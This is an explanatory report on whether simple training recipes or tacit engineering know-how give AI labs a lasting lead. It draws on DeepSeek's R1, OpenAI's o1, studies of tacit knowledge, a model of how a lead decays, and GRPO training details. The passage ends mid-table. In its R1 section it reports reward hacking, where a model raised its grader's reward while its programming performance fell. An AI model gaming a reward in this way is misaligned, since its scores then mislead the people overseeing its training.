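# Simple Recipes and Tacit Engineering Know-How as Sources of Lasting Advantage for AI Labs

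## How frontier models are built, and what labs try to keep secret

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the best that anyone can currently build. A few companies, known as labs, make them: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and several rivals in China. Labs have usually led one another by months, sometimes by a year or two. Part of any lead comes from money and chips, and the rest from knowledge. Some of that knowledge consists of recipes, methods that take a few sentences to state and that a competent team can follow with ordinary tools. Some is know-how, the practical ability to make a very large system work. Know-how is spread across people, teams, code and habits, and nobody has fully written it down. Whether either kind of knowledge can keep one lab ahead for long matters to investors and to governments that now treat AI as a source of national power.

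### The stages of making a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are short chunks of text, mostly words or parts of words. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that it multiplies and adds to turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the predictions.

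Before training a model, engineers collect text from the web, books and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. They also pay people to write good answers or grade the model's own. This work rarely makes for an elegant paper, and even labs that publish a lot about their models often disclose the least about their data.

The next stage is pre-training. The model goes through trillions of tokens, predicting each next one, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the right tokens likelier. The whole process is called a training run, and it produces a base model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore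 needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A GPU (a chip that does many multiplications at once) sustaining 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 380 years to do this. Labs therefore connect thousands of GPUs into a cluster. A cluster of 10,000 would finish in about two weeks if no GPU failed or had to wait for the others. In practice some fail and many wait, and much of the know-how at this stage lies in dealing with these problems.

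Secrets about pre-training are easy to price. If a lab spends $1 billion on a run and a small code change cuts the bill by a tenth, the change is worth $100 million to the lab, however few lines it took. In a July 2024 interview, translated in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gave a rough estimate of the total effect of such advantages. He said the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power of the best labs abroad because of weaker model designs and training methods, and perhaps twice as much again because they got less out of their data, for a combined factor of four.

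The same interview has a good example of the difference between having an idea and making it work. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model with a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets each token in a language model draw on the ones before it. The design, multi-head latent attention, cut the memory that attention needs to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Liang says that a young researcher thought of it after looking over how attention designs had evolved. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. The idea is now in a published paper, which saves rivals some of those months, though probably not all of them.

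A base model is good at continuing text and not much else. Labs next train it on examples of helpful answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked. On John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described pre-training as learning by imitation and reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error. By his account, models that "reason" before answering are simply the result of adding reinforcement learning to pre-training. The model writes a lot of text, gives an answer, and learns from how the answer turned out. The reward rule can be very short, but a lab also has to build an extensive supply of tasks, programs that check the answers, and systems that run millions of attempts.

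Serving is the last stage, when the finished model answers users. Engineers process many people's requests together, store intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, and spread the model over several chips. Outsiders can see the effects of this work only in the price. When DeepSeek released V2, it charged one yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of running Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to the interview's introduction. ByteDance soon matched the price with its flagship model, and other large Chinese companies cut theirs. Liang says that their costs were much higher than his and that he had not expected anyone to follow at a loss. If he is right, rivals could quickly match DeepSeek's price but not its costs, though he is not a neutral source on their finances.

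How much of this an outsider can learn depends on what a lab releases. Customers of a closed model see only the text it returns. If a lab publishes its model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt the model, but the lab keeps the training data and the record of failed attempts. A rival needs a paper or the training code to learn the method, and even a careful paper leaves out what its authors take for granted.

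### o1 and R1

This became a public question after OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote a long chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning before a final answer) and did far better than earlier systems at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more of it, but it did not publish the method and hid the raw chain of thought from users. Rivals now knew that such a model could be built and had a strong hint about how.

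DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1 with freely downloadable parameters and a paper describing its training, which relied on rewarding correct answers. By the end of that month, DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's store (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's head start was longer than the four months between the two releases, because it had worked on the approach for some time before it showed anything. It had also announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model OpenAI had already released, not with its latest work. Even so, DeepSeek's paper made public a method that OpenAI had kept secret.

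In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had found no shortcut. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year as methods improve, and DeepSeek's model fit that trend. He was worried that a Chinese company had for the first time produced the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. At a fourfold annual decline, four months of progress reduces costs by a factor of about 1.6. A four-month lead is therefore useful, but a rival with enough money could in principle close it by spending 1.6 times as much on computing.

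A decisive advantage would be a lead large enough that its holder could prevail over all rivals before they caught up. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever dominates AI will have military and economic dominance everywhere. Many researchers also expect AI to speed up AI research, which might make a few months' head start grow instead of shrink. A lab would have very strong reasons to guard a secret method that gave it such a lead.

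On the face of it, o1 was the closest thing yet to a test of whether a secret method gives a lab a lasting advantage. OpenAI had found a new way to improve models and had told nobody how. The quick arrival of R1 suggests that the methods that matter most are simple, and that simple methods leak or get rediscovered. But DeepSeek could follow only because it already had a strong base model, a cluster, and a team that had spent years working on both. Most organisations could not have made use of OpenAI's hint or DeepSeek's paper. R1 is therefore evidence both that recipes spread quickly and that know-how matters, and it cannot settle by itself whether a decisive secret would be more like a recipe or more like know-how.

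### What Amodei and Liang have said

Amodei made his best-known remark on secrets at the same Council on Foreign Relations event, while summarising Anthropic's advice to the new American administration. After covering export controls on chips and government testing of models, he turned to industrial espionage. He said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding, and that he wanted the government's help. He gave no example. He was describing how valuable such secrets are and how easily they could be stolen, and did not say how long one lasts when nobody steals it.

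He came closer to that in August 2025, when Collison put the line back to him as a business problem. Collison said that drug companies have patents and the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies manages to keep its staff, but an AI lab's employees take its ideas home every evening. Amodei granted that some secrets fit in a few lines, but he thought that as the field matures, advantage has more to do with know-how and the ability to "build complex objects". Simple ideas, such as a small change to the standard model design, tend to be "independently discovered" or soon become common knowledge. Other things are hard or tedious to implement, or take a knack. He said these are harder to leak and "substantially more defensible" because a group holds them collectively. Later he compared models to cakes, saying that one chef cannot make a cake exactly as another does, even when asked to.

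The two statements are compatible, because a trick can be worth $100 million to the lab that has it this year and be in everyone's code the next. Each also suited its occasion. In March Amodei was asking for protection, and in August he was explaining to a fellow founder why his company's position would hold. He gave no data for either. Anthropic's practices are perhaps better evidence than its chief executive's statements. By his account, the company tells employees only the secrets they need to know, as an intelligence agency would, and works hard to keep people, with what he claims is the highest retention rate of any AI company. Limiting access makes most sense for secrets that one person could carry off in their head, and retention for abilities that a whole team holds, so Anthropic evidently thinks it has both.

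Liang had taken up the same question a year earlier, in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. His interviewers asked what DeepSeek's moat was if it gave its innovations away, and whether others would quickly copy its new attention design. He answered that against disruptive technology, any moat that comes from keeping things closed is temporary, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. His own company bore this out within six months. He said DeepSeek's moat was its team, whose members grow, accumulate know-how and form an organisation able to innovate. Asked later whether technology could open up a real gap at all, he said that there are no secrets in technology but that replication takes time and money. He gave the example of Nvidia's chips, which are in theory easy to reproduce, though a new team would need years to catch up with the next generation.

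Liang and Amodei mean slightly different things by know-how. Amodei means things Anthropic has already built that others would struggle to rebuild. Liang cares less about any particular thing, which is why he can publish it; for him the asset is the group of people who will produce the next one. If a lab lost its code but kept its staff, it would be ruined on Amodei's view but only delayed on Liang's. Liang has an interest in his view, because a founder who gives his models away needs investors to believe that doing so does not hurt the business. He also says that publishing helps him attract talent.

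A more recent statement of Liang's views comes from an unconfirmed transcript. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan, in May 2026, and in July a document spread on the Chinese internet as the transcript of his four-hour online meeting with investors. Momentum Works, a firm that writes on Asia's digital economy, translated part of it and warns that Liang has not confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its second round days after remarks "widely attributed" to him went viral. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the minutes as real and mentions reports that Liang was furious at the leak. These reports make it likely that the meeting took place and that the document reflects it, but they do not confirm any single sentence.

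His reported remarks to investors fit the 2024 interview. He reportedly said that the gap between model companies comes down to "time and cost", in the Momentum Works translation, so none of them will make windfall profits. Much of the remaining difference, he said, lies in data that skilled people have written or checked by hand, and half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. He was less clear about why DeepSeek lags there, blaming the expense in one answer and saying in another that money is not the constraint, and that the work takes time and Chinese labs had begun in earnest only half a year before. He described his staff as ordinary people who work well together, and reportedly called the team's stability the company's one core interest. He also reportedly said that a rival who downloads DeepSeek's models still cannot run them as cheaply as DeepSeek does, and that chip supply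 is the main thing separating China from the United States.

That last point complicates the argument, since a lab can be behind because it lacks hardware, not because it lacks a secret. Where knowledge does matter, two executives with opposite policies on publication agree that simple ideas do not stay private for long. They disagree, or are vague, about how much tacit knowledge is worth and how many months of lead it provides. This report needs evidence on a narrower question than either of them addressed, which is whether any method, simple or tacit, could give a lab a large enough gain, and stay out of rivals' reach for long enough, to be decisive.

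## What makes knowledge easy or hard to copy

Sociologists and economists have spent more than half a century studying how people copy techniques, and their cases do not fit neatly into Amodei's division between simple ideas that spread and complex objects that do not. Some secrets short enough to write on a card have been kept for generations, and anyone can download some of the most complicated software ever written.

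### Knowing more than one can say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the subject its central idea in the 1950s and 1960s. He observed that people can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot say how, and he thought much skill was like this. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, but few could state the rule. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) quotes his conclusion that an art nobody can specify in detail can be passed on only "by example from master to apprentice".

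Later writers disagree over whether tacit knowledge has to stay tacit. Some management scholars treat it as a stock that a company can convert into documents, and others object that this misreads Polanyi. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, suggest that both sides are partly right. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has asked the right question, while other knowledge is lost when its owner tries to spell it out, as when Polanyi's pianist falters after paying attention to the fingers. They argue from the behaviour of a computer memory, so this is more an analogy than evidence about people, but the distinction is useful. Much of what engineers at an AI lab know is probably tacit only because nobody has asked. An engineer who has never written down why a training run uses a particular setting could usually do so in an afternoon if there were a reason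 to.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic field study of tacit knowledge, examined how laboratories learned to build a new laser. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had made a gas laser work at atmospheric pressure. The equipment for this "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler of its two versions could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Physicists had by then published a good deal about the laser, but nobody he interviewed had built a working one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser,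 or had taken on someone who had worked in one.

Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the thing but never enough for anyone else to do it. But the builders often did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a large capacitor that feeds the laser's top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench, which would make the wire up to the electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would see a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One laboratory found the machining impossible, and Collins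 estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The unsuccessful builders lacked a sentence or two of advice, to keep the wire short and not worry about the electrodes. Knowledge can evidently be tacit without being long or deep. This advice was hard to pass on because nobody knew it needed saying. Someone who had read everything but built nothing couldn't pass it on either. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never made a laser. He also warns that he chose a case likely to show the effect strongly, because the field was new and few of its skills were part of a physicist's ordinary training.

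*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported that sapphire crystals kept ringing for a remarkably long time after being set vibrating. Laboratories elsewhere had never measured more than about an eighth of the best Russian figure. In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and then hosted a Russian physicist for a week, but still could not match the Russian results. It came within range of them only in June 1999, when the physicist returned for another week.

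Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that people pass on during such visits. The first is concealed, because the expert wants to keep it or a journal has no room for it. The second goes unsaid because the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. The third is knowledge the expert can only show, such as how much pork fat to put on the silk thread from which the crystal hangs. The fourth consists of habits that matter, though nobody has noticed that they do. The fifth resembles the ability to speak grammatically, which people pick up without knowing how they do it. Collins thought the fifth kind played no part in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the same scientific background.

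The Glasgow physicists thought they had mainly learned patience. Their visitor would spend days changing tiny details before he believed a poor result, where they would have accepted it after a morning. Another physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser takes so long to line up that nobody would persist without knowing it could work. An existence proof, the public knowledge that something can be done, is therefore useful even without instructions. Followers who have one, as OpenAI's rivals did once it released o1, can infer that a failure is probably their own fault and that it is worth continuing.

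Tacit knowledge also becomes less tacit over time. Visitors notice what insiders took for granted, scientists work out why a habit matters, a skill spreads through a profession, or somebody builds a ready-made device that does the difficult part. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently, so personal contact is not the only route. In a 2010 book, Collins regrouped tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Taber (2013) explains in a review that collective knowledge is held by a society rather than by any one person. If some of a lab's know-how is collective, a rival could hire one of its engineers without gaining the ability.

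### What it costs to move knowledge

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, proposed the word "sticky" for information that is expensive to transfer. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular seeker can use. Economists had long assumed that information was hard to keep secret and cheap to send, so the owner of a secret could not safely sell it even once, because the buyer could reproduce it for next to nothing. In *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, he notes that tacit information is one kind of sticky information. Information can also be sticky because there is a great deal of it, or because the seeker lacks the background to use it, so the same document may take one team a day to use and another a year.

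Von Hippel's definition also counts any price the owner charges. For AI secrets, it is more useful to leave out prices and security measures and ask what a transfer would cost between two willing parties. Security measures can fail overnight, but a transfer that takes skilled people six months will still take about that long afterwards. Von Hippel cites a study by the economist David Teece of 26 international technology transfers between parties that wanted them to succeed. Passing on and absorbing know-how, excluding equipment and blueprints, accounted for 2 to 59 per cent of a project's total cost, with an average of 19 per cent.

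In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece examines whether the inventor or a follower ends up with the profit. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Part of Teece's explanation is how easily rivals can imitate a technology. He gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of a technology that is easy to protect, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution to planning problems, as one that is almost impossible to protect. Both are short enough to write down quickly. Teece notes that a firm can keep a trade secret only if it can sell the product without revealing the method. It is much harder to work out the formula from the syrup than to copy a published algorithm.

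His account of catalysts in the petrochemical industry is closer to the case of AI. A customer who breaks the licence and analyses a catalyst still cannot make it, because the catalyst depends on its physical structure and the customer cannot learn from the analysis how to produce that structure. Similarly, someone who downloads a model's parameters cannot learn from them how the lab produced them.

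The other part of Teece's explanation is complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the idea to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and service. A follower that already has them can overtake an inventor that does not. For an AI lab, the closest equivalents are a large cluster and a strong base model. When these are scarce, a method may stay with its inventor for years even though everyone understands it.

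Some successful companies do most things in full view, yet nobody matches them. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, explained this with a model that varies how many elements a strategy has and how much they affect one another. A copier can test 30 independent yes-or-no choices one at a time, in 30 experiments, but if the right answer to each depends on the others, the copier may have to search over a billion combinations. Rivkin showed that finding the best combination becomes computationally intractable. Copiers who improve one thing at a time soon get stuck at a mediocre combination that no single change improves.

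Copying the whole strategy at once does not solve the problem, because small mistakes do great damage in Rivkin's model. A copier with a 98 per cent chance of getting each of 50 parts right will get them all right only 36 per cent of the time. Intricacy can also hurt the leader, because an AI lab has to repeat its own success with every new model. A related simulation, *Reproducing Knowledge*, found that simple strategies are as easy for rivals to imitate as for their owner to repeat, and that very intricate ones are too hard for either to reproduce. The owner has an edge only at moderate complexity, and only if it understands the original success better than its rivals do. Both results come from models, and only experiments on real training systems could settle how strongly their parts interact.

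### Four properties behind "simple" and "complex"

People who call a secret simple or complex usually have one of four properties in mind and assume the other three follow. Description length is how much text or code a competent team needs to follow the method. Guessability is how likely an outsider is to discover the method unaided, which depends on the number of plausible guesses and the resources needed to test each one. Practice is the work needed to get from the description to a working system. The number of holders is how many people must take part to use or transfer the knowledge.

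A training setting can fit on one line and still be almost impossible to guess. For example, a lab might discover that one number in its training code, such as the rate at which the model's adjustments shrink over a run, should have an unusual value, and that the benefit appears only in very large runs. An outsider would not know which of several hundred settings to change, and cheap small-scale tests would not reveal the benefit. If a full-scale test costs $50 million, 20 guesses cost $1 billion. But anyone who learned the setting and its value could use it without practice, and one employee could memorize it and take it elsewhere.

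A secret that can be described briefly could last for years if the few people who know it stay and keep quiet, or spread everywhere within a week if one of them leaves or talks. Such a secret is therefore not necessarily leaky, but it is not sticky either, because passing it on takes no effort. Amodei's request for government help against espionage makes most sense for secrets like this.

Capable rivals may miss an idea that looks obvious afterwards. Collins called the simpler version of the TEA laser a very simple idea in retrospect. Yet he reports that it seems not to have occurred to a British and a French laboratory, though both were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the harder version.

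Published software, by contrast, can be complex and still easy to copy. PyTorch, a free library that many researchers use to build and train models, contains more than a million lines of code. Nobody could reproduce it by guesswork, and probably nobody understands all of it, but a rival can install it in minutes because its developers have already turned what they learned through practice into code and given it away. Laboratories do something similar when they eventually replace a delicate procedure with a device that anyone can switch on. However, a lab that depends on maintaining the code or changing it deeply still needs people with years of experience. Code that a lab has written for its own cluster may also be of little use to anyone with different machines.

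Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, falls in between. When a language model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token and uses them to produce each new one. In long texts, these lists fill much of a chip's memory. MLA instead stores one much shorter list per token, from which the model can recover the key and the value. A specialist could understand the idea in one reading, and since one young researcher thought of it, others might have too. But this short description leaves out a difficulty. Most current models mark a token's position by rotating its key, and this rotation blocks the shortcut that reduces the computation needed to work from the compressed list. DeepSeek solved this by putting the position in a small separate key.

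Some of the months of work that Liang described presumably went into finding that difficulty and a way round it, and some into establishing that the design worked in a large model at all. According to ChinaTalk, one AI researcher told the interviewers that such a proposal would normally be dropped at the decision stage, because hardly anyone had succeeded in modifying attention and most people lacked the confidence to try. After V2 came out, rivals no longer had that reason to hesitate, and they also had the fix, which takes a paragraph to state. The interview's introduction mentions that Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, applied the training setup in DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models. He may not have used MLA, but his example suggests that skilled readers could use the paper without visiting the people who wrote it.

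MLA took a great deal of practice to develop, but labs that copy it may not have to repeat most of that work. The TEA laser took less work, but each new laboratory had to redo much of it. How hard a method is to copy depends less on the pioneer's effort than on how much of the resulting knowledge the pioneer can write down. An outsider who knows only that a team of experts took nine months to develop a method cannot tell whether copying it will take nine months or nine days.

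### A simple model of a lead

A short equation shows what these differences do to a lead over time. It borrows from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a possible pause in AI development, in which a follower advances both by its own research and by a diffusion term, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Let G be the gap between leader and follower in months of progress, and let c be the copying rate, the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Then

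dG/dt = (leader's own pace − follower's own pace) − c × G

The part in brackets is how much faster the leader moves by its own efforts, in months of progress per calendar month. The last term grows with the gap because a follower further behind has more to copy. If the pace difference and the copying rate c are constant, the gap approaches the pace difference divided by c, and its distance from that level halves every 0.69/c months.

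As an invented example, suppose two labs are level and equally fast when one of them makes a discovery worth 12 months of progress. If the half-life of its lead is three months, a copying rate of about 23 per cent a month, the lead shrinks to six months after one quarter, three months after half a year, and about three weeks after a full year. To be six months ahead after that year, the leader would have needed a discovery worth 96 months of progress. If the half-life were a year instead, a discovery worth 12 months would be enough. In this example, slowing the copying fourfold does as much for the leader's position after a year as making the discovery eight times as large.

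Now suppose that no single discovery stands out, but the follower's own research yields only 0.8 months of progress for each month of the leader's, and the copying rate is 5 per cent a month. The gap settles at 0.2/0.05, or four months, because at that distance copying supplies the 0.2 months of progress that the follower fails to make by itself each month. If the labs start level, the gap reaches only 1.8 months after one year and 2.8 after two. But it does not fade, and if the copying rate doubles, it falls to two months and stays there.

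The kinds of know-how the two executives describe affect different parts of the equation. Amodei's complex objects lower the copying rate because rivals cannot easily rebuild them. Liang's moat is his team, which keeps the leader's own pace high but does not prevent copying.

Nobody has measured c for AI labs well enough to settle its value. Gan's model uses 10.6 per cent a month, which implies a half-life of about six and a half months. He chose this figure, together with the speed of the follower's own research, so that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. He did not estimate it from data on copying, and both targets are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure also does not carry over exactly, because his model measures the gap on an index of capability rather than in months.

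Regardless of that figure, Gan finds that a follower six months behind a leader that stops will usually need more than six months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes and the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. If the follower was getting 80 per cent of its progress from copying when the leader stopped, and its own research runs at a constant speed, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. A lab that relies mainly on copying can therefore get close to the leader quickly but still be slow to pass it.

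A constant copying rate is a better assumption for know-how that spreads through hiring, papers and visits than for a one-line secret. For the invented training setting, the copying rate is close to zero until somebody talks, and then the whole advantage disappears at once. The equation may also overestimate how fast weak followers copy. Von Hippel cites research by Cohen and Levinthal, who found that a firm's capacity to absorb outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. A lab several years behind may be unable to use most of what the leader publishes. Its copying rate would then fall as the gap widens, and the gap might never settle at a stable size. The leader's pace might not stay constant either, since a large enough lead might itself make the leader faster.

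## The simple recipe: rewarding correct answers

Outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, can be described in a few sentences. A model answers the same question several times, and a program checks each final answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely, without grading the reasoning. DeepSeek published its version in January 2025, and by March an academic group had tried it on ten other base models. Those trials help separate the recipe's effect from that of DeepSeek's other assets.

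### One step of training

Suppose a language model is given a competition problem whose answer is 12. It picks each token partly at random, so if it answers four times, it writes four different chains of thought. One ends in 12 and the other three don't. A short program, the checker, compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the rest. For a programming problem, the checker runs the submitted code against a set of tests instead.

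A reward given only at the end can still teach the model about the steps in between. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making an answer more likely means raising the probability of every token in it, including the useless ones. Over thousands of questions, useless steps appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out. Steps that tend to lead to right answers, such as substituting a result back into the equation, become more likely.

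DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to decide how hard to push each answer. GRPO turns the reward rᵢ of answer i into an advantage, Aᵢ, by comparing it with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If only one of them is right, its advantage is +3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

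Training then raises the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) × Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and G for the number of answers in the group. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, which produced it. If J contained only ρᵢAᵢ, training could keep raising the probability of one lucky answer. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round adds nothing further to J. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

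An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also clips, but it needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That prediction is hard when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group average instead, which is mostly a gain in convenience. In a small-model test described in the supplement to DeepSeek's 2025 Nature article, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, a common value in open-source code, but nearly as well once the engineers changed it to 1.0.

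### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek described the work in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and in a peer-reviewed Nature article that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The expanded preprint and the article give the same formula, training stages and scores. The abstract of the preprint's first version, from January, claimed performance comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. The article's abstract doesn't mention o1 and instead claims that reinforcement learning can bring out reasoning without human-written examples of it.

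R1-Zero was the experiment behind that claim. DeepSeek began with the base version of its V3 model, which was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of fine-tuning the base model on good answers before reinforcement learning, because it thought imitating people would narrow the range of approaches the model tried. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required markers.

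Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The answers also grew longer, and words of self-correction such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

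This change in style became the most famous part of the work. DeepSeek presents it as something the model developed for itself, but a decision by the engineers may have contributed to it. At about step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. The word "wait" also became much more frequent after step 8,000.

DeepSeek reported these scores itself. The company removed text from the training data that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with a test question, but concedes that this misses paraphrases. The V3 base model's data also run to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so they could include its questions. A leak alone would not explain the rise, because the base model had seen the same data and still scored only 15.6 per cent.

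R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style. R1-Zero had written the originals, and people and another model had tidied them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
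3. It fine-tuned the result on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning samples, mostly the model's own successful attempts, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, this time adding rewards from models trained to predict what people prefer.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that rule-based rewards come first because early reasoning skills are fragile, and that learned rewards become workable only once those skills are solid.

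| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests, %) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

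The extra work raised the AIME score by only two points, and R1 does worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science. R1 improved in programming and in the qualities that make a model pleasant to use. The simple recipe therefore accounts for most of R1's ability in mathematics but not for its usefulness as a product.

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for the December 2024 version of o1, and 2,029 on Codeforces, against o1's 2,061. It trailed o1 by about four points on graduate-level science and eight on a test of code editing. DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

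DeepSeek also reported what did not work. One alternative to checking the final answer is a process reward, in which a second model grades each step of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues say they avoided all learned graders for reasoning tasks because, in long training, a model learns to earn higher scores without getting better, a failure known as reward hacking. Retraining the grader would also have required more computing power and complicated the system. The preprint describes a case of reward hacking with the helpfulness grader, in which the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. The first version of the preprint also listed tree search, which explores many partial solutions, as an unsuccessful attempt. Process rewards and tree search were both reasonable guesses about how o1 worked, so a rival that read the paper could avoid two plausible methods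 that had failed for DeepSeek.

### The open reproductions

Other groups quickly tested whether the effect depended on DeepSeek's very large model. Most of these projects, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, used Qwen2.5, a family of free models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, suspected that this choice made the recipe look more effective than it was, because Qwen2.5's pre-training data included a lot of text written by other models and its base versions already followed instructions and checked their own work. They therefore trained ten base models from several families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GRPO with the same settings for every model, about 8,000 school and competition problems per model, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

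Accuracy rose in all ten. The table lists seven of them, with their average accuracy on six mathematics tests and their AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts.

| Base model | Six tests, before (%) | Six tests, after (%) | AIME, before (%) | AIME, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
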